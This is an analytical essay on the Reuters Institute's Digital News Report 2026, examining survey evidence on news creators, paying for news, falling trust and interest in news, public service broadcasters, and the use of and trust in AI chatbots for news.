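The Institute argues that creators mostly add to people's existing news habits. In the first episode of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) series on the report, Egan concluded that creators displace conventional news "not very much". Part of the evidence is that few people say creators meet all their needs. The Institute also finds that creators mainly explain and comment on news that others have broken, and that people who use creators use more established news brands than the average respondent.

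The Digital News Report 2026 checked that last finding in the two markets where creators are most popular, Nigeria and Kenya, and the two where they are least popular, Denmark and the Netherlands. In all four, online news brands reached a larger share of people who use creators than of the whole population. The only exception was the website of the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet.

This rules out the idea that creators' audiences have largely abandoned publishers. Creators may still reduce their audiences' use of publishers, but the loss could be hidden because people who are keen on news are likely to use more of everything. Suppose keen news followers used eight brands a week, then took up creators and dropped two brands, while everyone else used three brands and no creators. In a survey taken afterwards, creator users would still use twice as many brands as other people, although every one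 of them had cut back. A single survey cannot show what people would otherwise have read, so researchers would need to follow the same people over time, or run an experiment in which some people start using creators and others don't.

The Institute's measure of news brand use adds to the problem. The Reuters Institute's *Ireland* (2026) quotes the question, which covers brands people used online "via websites, apps, social media, and other forms of Internet access". Someone who sees a newspaper's clip on Instagram can therefore tick that newspaper. People who follow creators spend time on the platforms where this happens, which probably raises their count of brands. They could report using more brands than average while visiting fewer publishers' sites. The Institute's parallel question about offline use would be a better test because scrolling through a feed cannot inflate the answers.

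The Institute's own results also show signs that creators compete with traditional outlets. Respondents as a whole rate traditional outlets above creators for trustworthiness and impartiality. But people who get at least some of their news from creators rate creators higher on every quality the survey asked about, including those two. These people know both kinds of source and favour creators, which suggests that creators could take more of their time in future.

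France is probably the clearest case of a news creator competing with publishers. HugoDécrypte (Hugo Travers) reaches 28% of people under 35, twice as many as the broadcaster TF1 or the newspaper Le Figaro. He explains complex stories in short, neutral videos, so he may well depend on reporting by the publishers he competes with for viewers. TF1 has responded by working with another YouTuber, Gaspard G, on political interviews for the 2027 election.

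In the United States, people who say they get news only from creators are more likely than others to place themselves on the far left or far right. The Reuters Institute suggests that getting news this way could be reinforcing extreme views, though people with strong views may equally seek out creators who share them. The group is also very small. If it makes up 3% of a sample of about 2,000, it contains about 60 people, and a share near 50% among them would have a random margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

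### How many people pay

The Institute's press release describes news as becoming "harder to monetise". The survey offers only indirect evidence of this, because it measures how many people pay for news and not how much publishers earn. Across 20 richer countries where paywalls are fairly common, 17% of people said they had paid for online news in the past year, little changed from the 18% that Flashes & Flames' *'Trust in news' is stable but X soars* (2025) reported for 2025.

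| Paid for online news in the past year | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 40% | −2pp since 2025 |
| Ireland | 22% | +2pp since 2025, +10pp since 2020 |
| Australia | over 20% | +9pp since 2020 |
| United States | 16% | −4pp since 2025 |
| UK | 10% | little change |
| Average of 20 countries | 17% | −1pp since 2025 |

These figures cover donations and one-off payments as well as subscriptions. They also include some people who, when the Institute asks how they pay, say that access came free with another service, such as broadband, or that somebody else paid. The share of people who spend their own money on online news is therefore somewhat lower.

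The American figure of 16% is the least certain. It comes from the March repoll and is 4 points below the 2025 figure of 20%. The original poll found 13%, which would make the fall 7 points. If the samples of 2,000 were random, either fall would be too large to put down to chance. The share of Americans paying for news has probably fallen, but it is unclear from these polls by how much. Using the original figure would lower the 20-country average by only 0.15 percentage points.

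The Reuters Institute's *Norway* (2026) attributes the country's high rate of paying for news to local factors, including a strong tradition of reading news, an innovative industry, long-standing press subsidies and the absence of free newspapers. Ireland is more encouraging for publishers elsewhere because payment there has grown quickly from a low base. All four of its major quality newspapers introduced paid models over the past decade, which left readers with fewer free alternatives. Readers can still get free news from two public broadcasters, RTÉ and the BBC, which are among the five most used online sources there. The Irish Times Group now has about 150,000 print and digital subscribers, whose payments fully fund its journalism.

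Fletcher thinks the share of people who pay for news may have reached a ceiling, but notes that the Nordic countries show this ceiling can vary widely. In most markets it seems to be between 10% and 20%.

### Whether fewer visits mean fewer subscribers

Newspapers with paywalls find many of their subscribers among people who already visit their sites. Visitors read a few free articles, are asked to pay, and occasionally subscribe, a process publishers call the subscription funnel. The Reuters Institute argues that fewer people are entering this funnel, because the share who use publishers' websites and apps has fallen by 12 percentage points since 2021. A decline in visits from search engines and social networks could reduce the number further.

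The fall from 63% to 51% means publishers' sites have lost about a fifth of their weekly users. If those people had been as likely to pay as everyone else, and all the subscribers among them cancelled, a payment rate of 17% would drop to about 14%.

The Institute also gives a reason to expect a smaller effect. The people who stopped visiting were probably infrequent users, who were the least likely to subscribe. When they stop coming, a newspaper loses some advertising income but little subscription income.

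The steady payment rate fits this more hopeful view but does not confirm it. Existing subscribers can keep paying for years, so a fall in new subscriptions would take time to show. The core audience has also shrunk. "News lovers", the Institute's term for people who are very interested in news and follow it often, fell from 29% to 22% of respondents between 2021 and 2026. Those who remain are about as engaged and willing to pay as before.

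Cause and effect may also run the other way, since paywalls turn casual readers away. The Irish Times' *More people paying for news than ever before amid growing interest* (2025) covered the previous year's survey, which found that payment for news in Ireland had risen since 2015 while the online reach of the country's two most-read newspapers had fallen. The survey's Irish report suggested that the papers might be concentrating on a smaller, paying audience. For a publisher that makes this choice, falling reach is partly a result of its strategy.

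Many publishers now try to earn more from each subscriber. USA Today Co., the American newspaper group, lost 30% of its subscribers in 2025, while its average revenue per subscriber rose by 27%, partly because it ended heavy discounts. If both figures cover the same subscriptions, revenue from them fell by about 11% over the year (0.70 × 1.27 = 0.89).

The New York Times sells news in a bundle with puzzles, cooking and other content. The share of its subscribers who pay for news alone fell from 17% to 12% in 2025. Some smaller publishers are growing by selling news itself. The Mill Media, which runs local titles in six British cities, has about 13,000 paying subscribers.

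### Whom people pay, and why

Among people who pay for online news in the 20 countries, 56% pay a traditional news organisation. The figure is 80% in the UK but 39% in France, where 34% of payers pay outlets that began online, such as the investigative site Mediapart. About half of payers in South Korea and Hong Kong pay a news aggregator. The overview at one point describes the UK's 80% as a share of reader revenue, but it is a share of payers, who could choose several kinds of organisation.

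Some of the money people spend on news goes to individuals, mostly writers on newsletter services such as Substack. In the United States, 21% of those who pay for news pay an individual, or about 3% of all adults. Creators therefore compete with publishers for subscriptions as well as attention, though on a small scale so far. Video creators rely more on advertising and sponsorship.

Across the 20 countries, 81% of people who pay for news gave at least one direct benefit to themselves as a reason, most commonly useful content that they could not get any other way. Social reasons, such as supporting journalism because it matters to society, were given by 46%. Since people could give more than one reason, at least 27% must have given both kinds. In Ireland, the two leading reasons were content unavailable elsewhere (39%) and supporting journalism (38%), according to The Southern Star's *Two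 thirds trust local newspapers as other sources are less well perceived*.

Fletcher warns that it is difficult to ask people why they did something in the past. They may give the reason that sounds best, such as supporting journalism rather than wanting the crossword.

The Institute was surprised that social reasons for paying for news are least common in the Nordic countries, where the most people pay. In Canada, 63% of payers cite a social reason, nearly double the share in Finland, where 86% cite a direct benefit. Fletcher suggests that Nordic readers may not see journalism as under threat.

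The difference may also come from who pays in each country. Finns are about twice as likely to pay as Canadians, so roughly the same share of all adults in both countries pays at least partly for social reasons. Finland also has a large group of people who pay simply because they find the news useful. On this evidence, a publisher seeking Nordic levels of payment would do better to offer news people cannot get elsewhere than to appeal for their support.

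## Survey evidence on trust and interest in news

In 2026, 37% of respondents agreed with the statement "I think you can trust most news most of the time". The share had been 40% for three years. All the report's figures for overall trust in news, both globally and by country, come from responses to this statement.

The Reuters Institute reports that trust in news fell in 29 of the 48 markets, and by 5 percentage points or more in 19 of them. The biggest falls were in the Philippines (10pp), Ireland (9pp), and Thailand, Peru and Poland (8pp each). Trust fell by 5pp in both the UK, to 30%, and the United States, to 25%. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's article *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026) counts 38 markets with a fall of any size, including those too small for the Institute to treat as significant. Trust rose in only five markets: Kenya (3pp), Japan and Spain (2pp each), and Germany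 and Singapore (1pp each).

The 19 markets with large falls in trust account for most of the drop in the average. The five largest falls total 43 percentage points, and the other 14 must total at least 70. Averaged across all 48 markets, these falls make up about 2.4 points of the 3-point drop. Trust fell by roughly a point on average in the remaining 29 markets. A good explanation therefore has to account for why trust fell sharply in those 19 markets and why it did so this year.

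### What the statement measures

People answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. So the 63% who did not agree include people with no firm view as well as those who distrust the news.

The statement does not define "news", so one person may think of the evening bulletin and another of clips in a social media feed. If people's habits change, the news they think of may change too, and trust could fall even if nobody thinks worse of any particular newspaper or broadcaster.

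Agreement is also weak evidence that the news deserves trust. In *The link between changing news use and trust* (2025), Fletcher, Andı and colleagues distinguish trust, a judgement people make because they can rarely check the news themselves, from trustworthiness. In a country where the government controls the main channels, for example, people may be right to have little trust in the news.

The global averages cannot settle the claim that trust is at its lowest since 2015, because the set of countries has grown. Fletcher and colleagues instead measured changes within each country, using 333 national surveys from the *Digital News Report* that covered 46 countries and 667,001 respondents between 2015 and 2023. Trust fell in 24 countries, rose in 13 and showed no clear trend in nine. On average, it fell by about 0.08 on the five-point scale over the period.

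The 0.08-point drop can be roughly converted to percentage points for comparison with the 37%. In the study's statistical model, answers have a standard deviation of about one point. If opinion follows a bell curve with that spread, a 0.1-point drop in everyone's trust would move nearly 4% of people from "agree" to "neither", so a 0.08-point drop equals about 3 percentage points. By this estimate, trust fell about as much between 2025 and 2026 as it had in the average country between 2015 and 2023.

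### Whether the changing mix of sources explains the fall

People trust news less when they get it through platforms. In the survey, 22% of respondents trust news on social media, 15 points below trust in news overall, a difference the Reuters Institute calls the trust gap. Trust is 20% for answers from AI chatbots and, according to GIJN, 32% for news from search engines. The Institute argues that overall trust will tend to fall as people get more of their news from less trusted places, and it expects further falls.

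The argument is sensible, but a simple illustration shows that the effect is probably small. Suppose that 22% of the people who rely mainly on social media and video networks trust the news. They make up 30% of respondents, so trust among everyone else must be about 43% to give an average of 37%:

0.30 × 22% + 0.70 × 43.4% ≈ 37%

In 2021, 22% of people relied mainly on these platforms. With the same levels of trust in each group, the average would then have been:

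0.22 × 22% + 0.78 × 43.4% ≈ 38.7%

The growth of platforms would therefore have lowered trust by 1.7 percentage points over five years, or about a third of a point a year. For that growth alone to lower trust by 3 points in one year, about 14% of the population would have had to switch to relying mainly on platforms that year.

This illustration is weakest in its use of the 22% figure, which is the share of all respondents who trust news on social media. The share of heavy platform users who trust news in general may differ. Fletcher and colleagues offer a better comparison of the two groups. After accounting for age, gender, education and interest in news, they found that television news viewers scored 0.21 points higher on trust than non-viewers, while people who got news on social media scored 0.03 points lower than those who didn't.

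Someone who gets news only from television would therefore score 0.24 points higher on trust than someone who gets it only from social media, a gap of about 9 percentage points (pp). Someone who uses television, radio, print, and the websites of newspapers and broadcasters, but not social media, would score about 0.48 points higher than the social media user, or about 18pp. If the gap is between 9pp and 18pp, the growth of platforms since 2021 would have lowered average trust by 0.7 to 1.5pp. The real gap could be larger, because people who rely on platforms may also be less interested in news, which is a separate variable in the model.

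The mix of news sources in a country may also affect trust among people whose own habits haven't changed. In the same study, trust fell furthest in countries where television lost the most viewers and social media gained the most users, even after accounting for each person's own use of them. People on social media see a lot of criticism of journalists, and the study suggests that people may trust the news less in a country where everyone can dispute it in public.

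This wider effect allows a larger estimate. Between 2025 and 2026, television use fell by 2pp globally and social media use rose by 3pp. In the study's model, changes of this size are associated with a drop in trust of just over 0.03 points. That is about 1.2pp, or roughly 40% of the actual fall.

Even this may be an overstatement, since the study cannot separate cause from effect. People who lose trust in the news may stop watching bulletins, which would produce the same pattern. The study acknowledges this and says that yearly surveys are probably too infrequent to show which change comes first. It also found no evidence that trust is higher in countries where more people watch television news, although 46 countries are too few to rule out a link.

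The relationship between television and trust may also depend on press freedom. Most countries in the study have a fairly free press, and many of their broadcasters aim to be impartial. In the less free countries, the effects of both television and social media started to reverse. A shift from state television to YouTube could therefore raise trust in some places. Google and Meta funded the research, though its main result is unfavorable to social media companies.

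### Politics and attacks on the press

The Institute thinks that much of the fall in trust in news has causes outside journalism. It cites a long decline in trust in governments, parties and parliaments across many countries, and the *Edelman Trust Barometer*, which recorded a net fall of 16 percentage points in trust in national government leaders this year. Edelman is a public relations firm, and its British arm sponsors the *Digital News Report*. A sharp fall in trust in leaders fits the timing better than slow changes in news habits do. But the two falls may have a common cause, and the Edelman figure does not establish that one led to the other.

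Fletcher and colleagues found some support for a political explanation. Trust in news was usually lower in years when a country was more polarised than normal. Their results for television and social media held after they accounted for confidence in government, so politics and news habits may each play a part.

The Institute finds political instability, divisive elections and a noisier flow of information in the countries where trust fell most, naming the Philippines, Thailand, Peru and Poland. Ireland had the second-largest fall but is not on the list and does not obviously fit the description. The share of people in Ireland who pay for online news rose by 2 percentage points in the same year, which suggests that many people there still value particular newspapers.

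The Philippines is the best case for testing the explanations because trust fell furthest there and Chua (2026) gives detailed figures in *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*. Yvonne Chua teaches journalism at the University of the Philippines and writes the country's profile for the *Digital News Report*.

| 2026 (change since 2025) | Average of 48 markets | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in news | 37% (−3pp) | 28% (−10pp) |
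| Trust in news on social media | 22% | 19% |
| Concern about false news online | 62% (+4pp) | 66% (−1pp) |
| Sometimes or often avoid news | 42% (no change) | 51% (+3pp) |
| Get news on social media and video networks | 54% (+3pp) | 70% (+4pp) |
| Get news on television | 52% (−2pp) | 42% (−4pp) |

Filipinos moved towards platforms faster than the average. But applying the same calculation to the Philippine changes in television and social media use gives a fall of only about 2 percentage points, leaving 8 of the 10 points unexplained.

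Attacks on the press are a plausible cause of the fall in trust in the Philippines, but the dates don't fit neatly. Chua describes years of lawsuits, online harassment, killings of journalists and "red-tagging", the practice of publicly accusing people of links to communist rebels. The attacks continued from Rodrigo Duterte's presidency into that of Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Yet trust rose from 27% in 2020 to 38% in 2025 during these attacks, then fell almost all the way back within a year. They may have kept trust low over the long run, but something else must have changed between the 2025 and 2026 surveys.

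Part of the fall may also be due to chance. If the 2025 survey happened to draw an unusually trusting sample, the next one would show a drop even if opinion had not changed. Sampling error of the usual size could account for about 3 of the 10 points, so most of the fall is probably real.

In the Philippines, the gap in trust in news between income groups is larger than the change in trust over the last year. Among Filipinos on low incomes, 23% trust the news, compared with 43% of those on high incomes. Respondents with little education are also less trusting (21%) than university graduates (32%). Across 46 countries, by contrast, Fletcher and colleagues found that graduates were slightly less trusting on average.

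In the United States, trust differs more clearly by politics. It is 15% on the political right, 10 points below the national figure and close to the lowest for any political group in the survey, 14% among the Greek left. The Reuters Institute attributes the American decline to deepening political divisions and sustained political pressure on the news. Attacks on the press by politicians they support could explain the low trust among people on the right, but so could a belief that most news organisations lean left. The survey did not directly measure how many of these attacks people heard or whether they believed them.

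### Dissatisfaction with news coverage

The survey asked people how well the media in their country had covered six subjects: climate change, the cost of living, the war in Ukraine, the conflict in the Middle East, immigration and Donald Trump's second term. On average globally, the media did not get a positive rating for any of them. Immigration had the worst rating among the figures the Reuters Institute highlights, with the share of people who said the media did a bad job 11 percentage points higher than the share who said it did a good one.

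People who distrust the news in general tend to criticise all its coverage. In France, this group rated the media badly on every subject, but ranked the subjects in roughly the same order as the rest of the population did. On immigration, their "bad" ratings exceeded "good" ones by 56 points. This suggests that people's general attitude to the media affects their views of particular coverage at least as much as poor coverage lowers their trust.

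Immigration is different because even French people who trust the news think the media cover it badly. In the UK, people on the left are the most unhappy with immigration coverage, although most of the pressure to change policy has come from the right. People on the right are dissatisfied too, more than they are with coverage of any other subject. A newspaper or broadcaster could hardly satisfy both groups by moving its coverage left or right.

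Anger about immigration coverage is nevertheless a poor explanation for the fall in trust. The Institute reports no earlier ratings, so this survey can't show whether opinion of the coverage got worse. Chua reports that the media in the Philippines received their best rating on immigration. On every subject, the most common Filipino answer was that the media had done neither a good nor a bad job, which is hard to reconcile with coverage of these stories causing a 10pp fall in trust.

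Satisfaction also varies with where people get their news. Spaniards who rely mainly on social media and video networks gave negative ratings on all six subjects, while those who rely mainly on television gave positive ratings on three. People who rely on platforms were also more critical globally. They may be judging what they see in their feeds, or may have moved to platforms because they already disliked television news.

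### Owners, politicians and other influences on the news

The Institute asked people in 26 markets how much influence various groups have on news coverage. According to GIJN, 70% said that media owners were influential and 70% said the same of politicians and the government, compared with 59% for advertisers and 57% for experts. In the United States and Australia, people considered owners more influential than any other group.

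GIJN calls this "undue influence", but the question published with the results was only about how influential each group is. Most people would probably object to politicians shaping the news, and fewer would object to experts doing so. The Institute treats a lack of expert influence as a warning sign.

Serbia and Slovakia stood out on most of these measures. People there saw politicians and organised crime as highly influential and experts as having little influence, and both countries are among the five with the lowest trust in news. These perceptions may help explain why trust is low in some countries, but they don't explain the fall in 2026. The Institute gives no figures on these perceptions from earlier years, and beliefs about who controls the press seem unlikely to change as quickly as trust did in Ireland or Poland.

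None of these explanations accounts for the whole fall in trust. The shift to platforms has the best statistical support but has been too gradual to explain such a sudden drop. Political upheaval fits the speed of the fall and several of the countries where it happened, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. A stronger test would check across all 48 markets whether trust fell most where political conflict had risen most in the past year.

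### Trust in individual news brands

The Institute also asks people whether they trust particular newspapers, broadcasters and websites, and concludes that trust in most of these brands is holding up better than trust in news overall. In the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* (2026), lead author Jim Egan says people "continue largely to trust news providers they are most familiar with".

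In the five markets where overall trust in news fell most, it fell much further than the trust rating of any individual brand. In the Philippines, most brands' ratings changed by no more than about 3 percentage points. The share of Filipinos who consider these brands trustworthy ranges from the high 50s to the mid-60s per cent, about twice the share who trust the news overall.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The brands on the list are well known, whereas "most news" can include partisan websites, gossip and anything else a person has seen. A Filipino who trusts four major broadcasters and distrusts everything on Facebook could reasonably disagree that most news is trustworthy. The two measures are therefore likely to differ in level, and changes over time are more informative.

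Many Philippine news brands have gradually lost trust over the longer term. Chua found that most were below their first recorded rating, typically by 3 to 10pp. Overall trust swung widely but was about the same in 2026 as in 2020. In the past year alone, brand ratings held up while overall trust fell sharply.

The United States is a more serious exception. In one year, trust in CBS News and Fox News fell by 10pp each and trust in CNN fell by 6pp, compared with a 5pp fall in overall trust. All three are among the country's best-known news organisations, so familiarity did not prevent these falls. Fox News attracts mainly conservative viewers, so one side's hostility to the "mainstream media" is unlikely to explain all three.

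The Institute's conclusion therefore holds for most brands in most markets, as its press release says, but it isn't a general rule about well-known brands. It is also only partly reassuring for publishers, because they can keep people's trust and still lose visits to their websites. The share of people who use publishers' own websites has fallen by 12 percentage points since 2021.

### Problems with ranking countries and news brands by trust

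Trust in the United States is the seventh lowest of the 48 markets, but a difference of a few places often means little, because sampling error alone can produce a gap of nearly 3 percentage points between two countries. The comparison between the American right and the Greek left is even less certain, because each group is only part of a national sample.

Differences in language and culture are a larger problem for comparing countries. People in different countries may understand "trust" and "news" differently, and some may agree more readily with survey statements. Fletcher and colleagues studied changes within countries partly to avoid this problem. The samples also differ. Kenya's consists of younger English-speakers, so its ranking is weak evidence about the country as a whole.

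Trust rankings can also be unfair to news brands that politicians attack. If a government repeatedly calls an accurate newspaper a liar, its supporters will probably rate the newspaper as untrustworthy, and the low score will partly measure how well the government's campaign worked. If an international ranking then publishes the score without that context, the government can cite it as evidence that its accusations were right. In countries such as the Philippines, where journalists face lawsuits and violence, this could endanger journalists as well as hurt a publisher's reputation.

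The Institute's researchers accept the main point of this objection. Four of them were among the 11 authors who distinguished trust from trustworthiness, and the 2026 report attributes part of the decline to attacks on journalists. Brand scores are still useful for following one publisher over time or seeing which groups distrust it. They are a poor guide to which publisher is most accurate, because judging accuracy would require checking the reporting.

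### Interest in news and news avoidance

Interest in news has fallen more than trust has. Across the 46 markets with figures for both years, the share of people who say they are very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% in 2021 to just under 46% in 2026. Part of the decline may be a return to normal, since the pandemic made news relevant to people's daily lives in 2021. But in the Philippines, interest was still falling well after the pandemic. It dropped from 69% in 2020 to 49% in 2025 and 43% in 2026.

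The same trend appears in how people use news. "Casual users", who typically follow the news about once a week and have little interest in it, rose from 16% to 25% of respondents between 2021 and 2026. The balance between enthusiastic and casual users changed most in Asia and least in North America. The share of enthusiastic users did not change in Japan (30%), South Korea (24%), Canada (23%) or Australia (22%).

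Fletcher and colleagues found that people who were more interested in news trusted it more in 91% of their 333 surveys, a more consistent link than with age, gender or education. But interest and trust can move in opposite directions over time. In the Philippines, interest fell by 20 percentage points between 2020 and 2025, while trust rose by 11 points.

News avoidance is a separate measure from interest, because people who are interested in news can still avoid it when it upsets them. In 2026, 42% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, the same as in 2025 but up from 29% in 2017. The figure was 60% or more in Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Turkey.

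News avoidance can change quickly in response to events. It rose by 9 percentage points in Norway and 7 in Denmark, which the Reuters Institute links to the Greenland crisis and, in Norway, also to heavy coverage of two scandals involving Crown Princess Mette-Marit. These increases may disappear next year, but they show that high trust in the media does not stop people from growing tired of a story.

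### Concern about false news

The share of people who worry about telling real news from fake online rose by 4 percentage points (pp) to 62%. Concern was highest in Nigeria and Kenya, followed by the UK, Australia and Portugal. Concern rose by at least 4pp in every Western European market, including 8pp in the Netherlands and 9pp in Belgium. Brazil was the only market where concern clearly fell, by 3pp.

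The Institute links the European increase in worry about false news to deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), low-quality AI content and politically motivated falsehoods. The survey measures this worry, not how much false news people saw, so greater publicity about deepfakes could raise the figure even if the amount of false news stayed the same.

At the national level, rising concern about false news is not closely matched by falling trust in news. In Germany, concern rose by at least 4pp and trust also rose, by 1pp, while in the Philippines trust fell by 10pp although concern barely moved. Some worried people may turn to news brands they know, which would support trust in those brands even as those people become more suspicious of everything else online.

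Worry has not stopped people from using platforms either. The Institute thinks people put convenience ahead of confidence because they are already on social media for other reasons and come across news there.

### Support for impartial news

Impartial news remains the most common preference. When the Institute asked which kind of news people prefer, 48% chose news without a particular point of view, down from 51% in 2020. The proportion who prefer news that shares their own point of view also fell, by 4 percentage points to 20%, partly because more people answered "don't know". The small drop in support for impartiality therefore did not come from a shift towards partisan news.

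Elsewhere, the overview gives a slightly lower figure of 45% for people who prefer news that does not take sides, and does not explain the difference. Almost the same share, 46%, think such news is best for other people in society, which makes it less likely that respondents want impartial news for others but partisan news for themselves.

There are some large exceptions to the global average. Only 23% of Filipinos prefer news without a point of view, while 30% want news that shares their view and another 30% want news that challenges it. In the UK and the United States, people on the right are less keen than others on news without a point of view, while in Japan people on the left are less keen on it.

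Supporting impartiality is also easier than recognising it. Two people who want neutral coverage of immigration can watch the same report and each conclude that it favours the other side. That would explain how impartiality can have broad support while unhappiness with immigration coverage is widespread.

### Public service news

Public service broadcasters, such as the BBC, usually receive public money and have a duty to be impartial. In 26 countries with a significant public service broadcaster, the Institute asked people whether that broadcaster's news has a good or bad effect on life in the country. Overall, 37% said good, 22% said bad and 35% said neither.

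Opinion was most favourable in four Nordic countries and Portugal, where 53% saw a positive effect and 11% a negative one. In Switzerland, the figures were 42% and 14%. In a referendum on 8 March 2026, Swiss voters later rejected a proposal to cut the broadcaster SRG SSR's funding sharply.

Negative views outweighed positive ones in five countries, including France and Slovakia. Overall trust in news was low in all five, between 19% and 32%. Their public broadcasters had also faced reorganisations, funding cuts or pressure from politicians, so it is hard to tell whether people were reacting to the news itself or to the disputes around it.

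People can trust a public broadcaster without thinking it is good for the country. In the UK and the Czech Republic, most people consider public service news trustworthy, but opinion about its effect on society is mixed. Politics probably explains part of this. In most countries, people on the right are more likely to see a negative effect, and the divisions are especially wide in Germany, Spain, the UK and the United States. In Italy, however, the criticism comes more from the left.

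Deborah Turness, the former chief executive of BBC News, acknowledged one source of such criticism in February 2026. She doubted that BBC newsroom staff would vote for Reform UK, a right-wing party opposed to high immigration, at the same rate as the country, and said journalists therefore had to work harder to be impartial.

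## Survey evidence on AI chatbots as a source of news

AI chatbots are among the least trusted sources of news in the survey, but their audience is growing. In 2026, 10% of respondents had used one for news in the past week, up from 7% in 2025. Chance alone would move a 48-market average of this size by only about 0.3 percentage points, so the growth is real, at least among people who join online panels. The Reuters Institute calls the growth fast rather than explosive, and notes that AI use for other purposes is growing faster.

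Only 1% of respondents say AI chatbots are their main source of news, or roughly one in ten of those who use them for news. By comparison, more than half of the people who get news on social media and video networks say those are their main source.

Use of chatbots for news doubled within a year in Spain, Greece (to 12%) and South Korea (to 14%), but did not grow in the United States, the UK, France or Germany. The UK has the lowest figure of any market, at 4%, and Press Gazette reported that American use stayed at 6%. Chatbots are widely available in the United States, so availability does not explain the difference.

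Chatbots tend to be more popular for news in countries where many people already get news through search engines, aggregators, social media and video networks than in countries where people usually go straight to publishers. Amy Ross Arguedas suggested on the Reuters Institute's podcast that people may be adding chatbots to their existing platform habits. Age could account for part of the pattern, since young people use chatbots most and some of the countries with heavy platform use have young populations or, like Kenya and Nigeria, young survey samples. But age cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea has an ageing population.

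### Who uses chatbots for news

Among people aged 18–24, 17% use chatbots for news each week, compared with 5% in the oldest age group. Use has risen most since 2025 among people aged 25–34, by 4 percentage points.

People who use chatbots for news also tend to follow the news closely. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of "news lovers", its most engaged group, use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Use is also higher among people who are very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%), which the Institute attributes to their greater interest in news. Ross Arguedas thinks interest matters so much because people have to make the effort to open a chatbot and type a question, whereas they often see news on social media without looking for it.

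News lovers make up 38% of chatbot news users, compared with 22% of all respondents. The overview describes chatbot news use as "predominantly by those most interested in news". If that phrase refers to news lovers, it is overstated, because 62% of chatbot news users are not in that group.

Adding chatbots to social media and video networks raises the share of people who get news from any of them only from 54% to 56%. This implies that about eight in ten chatbot news users also get news on social media or video networks, though the published figures are rounded and the true overlap could be between about 70% and 90%. If chatbot users were no more likely than other people to get news on those networks, the combined total would have been nearly 59%.

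Chatbots have therefore added few people to the total audience for news on platforms. They may still take time away from publishers, but a single survey cannot show whether they do, just as it cannot for news creators.

A second survey offers more direct evidence. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the United States. Its co-author Simon (2026) writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that people who use AI for information say they use news less as a result, and search engines less still. This suggests that AI is displacing some news use and that search companies may have more to lose than publishers, although the finding concerns information of every kind and relies on people's own accounts of how their habits have changed.

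### What people use chatbots for, and why

The most common use of chatbots for news is asking follow-up questions (42% of users), which a newspaper article or social media feed cannot answer. About a third use them to get the latest news (35%), summarise it (34%) or judge how reliable a news source is (33%), and 30% use them to make news easier to understand. Few people ask chatbots how the news media work or have them convert a story into another format, such as video.

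The Institute asked how people use AI chatbots for news in 45 markets, and asking follow-up questions came first in 33. Getting the latest news came first in Taiwan and South Korea, where many people are used to news aggregators. Summarizing news came first in the UK and Canada, and making news easier to understand came first in Austria. Judging sources ranked highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low.

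These national rankings are much less certain than the global figures. Only 4% of about 2,000 British respondents use chatbots for news, so the British ranking is based on around 80 people. Even in a random sample of that size, a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. For the roughly 280 users in the South Korean sample, the margin would still be about 6 points. The global percentages are based on around 9,000 users, so chance barely affects them.

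The most common reasons people give for using chatbots for news are wanting more depth or explanation (42%) and finding AI faster than other ways of getting news (39%). People also cite chatbots' ability to summarise complicated stories (36%), answer any question (35%), compile stories from different outlets (35%) and translate news into a preferred language (33%). Fewer say a chatbot is the first place they go for most things (24%) or that they prefer interacting with one (23%).

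People came to use social media for news largely because they were already using it for other things. Most people who get news from chatbots do not yet give that kind of reason. If people start going to chatbots first for everything else, they could also get more news from them without becoming more interested in news.

Publishers could meet some of this demand themselves, for example with clearer writing, summaries and explainers that anticipate readers' questions. Ross Arguedas thinks they would struggle to match a chatbot's personalised answers, and would do better to invest in distinctive journalism than to build general AI tools. Helping readers judge which news sources are reliable is especially awkward for publishers, because they have an interest in the answer.

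### Trust among users and non-users

Across the 48 markets, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots. The share is 44% among people who use them and 17% among those who do not. The overall figure is so low because non-users make up nine-tenths of the sample:

0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% = 4.4% + 15.3% ≈ 20%

The same percentages can be turned into numbers of people:

| Of every 1,000 respondents | Trust news from chatbots | Do not say they trust it | Total |
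|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Do not use them for news | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 197 | 803 | 1,000 |

About 22% of the people who trust chatbots use them for news (44 of 197), roughly three times the rate among everyone else (7%, or 56 of 803). But more than half of the people who use chatbots for news do not say they trust what they get.

The Institute thinks trust plays an important part in whether people take up chatbots. Countries with more trust in chatbots have more users. In the UK, for example, trust (6%) and use (4%) are both the lowest in the survey. The relationship is considerably stronger for chatbots than for social media. The Institute's explanation is that people choose to use a chatbot, whereas they may see news on social media whether or not they trust it.

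Experience could produce the same pattern. People who try a chatbot and like its answers may come to trust it, while those who find mistakes may lose trust and stop using it. Both would widen the trust gap between users and non-users, even if trust didn't affect who tried chatbots. Other factors, such as enthusiasm for new technology or the tone of a country's media coverage of AI, could also affect both trust and use.

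A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could repeatedly ask the same people about their trust and use, or randomly assign some people to use a chatbot for news and measure whether their trust changes. Checking whether use grew most between 2025 and 2026 in the countries where trust was already high would be cheaper but would give weaker evidence.

Forecasts depend on whether trust in chatbots leads to use or use leads to trust. If trust leads to use, there is plenty of room for growth, because non-users who already trust chatbots outnumber current users by about three to two. If use leads to trust, the overall share of people who trust chatbots should rise as more people try them. That share would be about 22% if 20% of people used chatbots and trust levels among users and non-users stayed the same.

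Simon's account gives reason to doubt that trust is the main attraction. Asked why they use AI, 64% of people chose faster and easier answers and 56% chose being able to use ordinary language. Only 21% said AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. The question was about AI in general, so the results do not directly contradict the Institute's view of news. People may need a minimum of trust before they use a chatbot, and then use it because it is quick.

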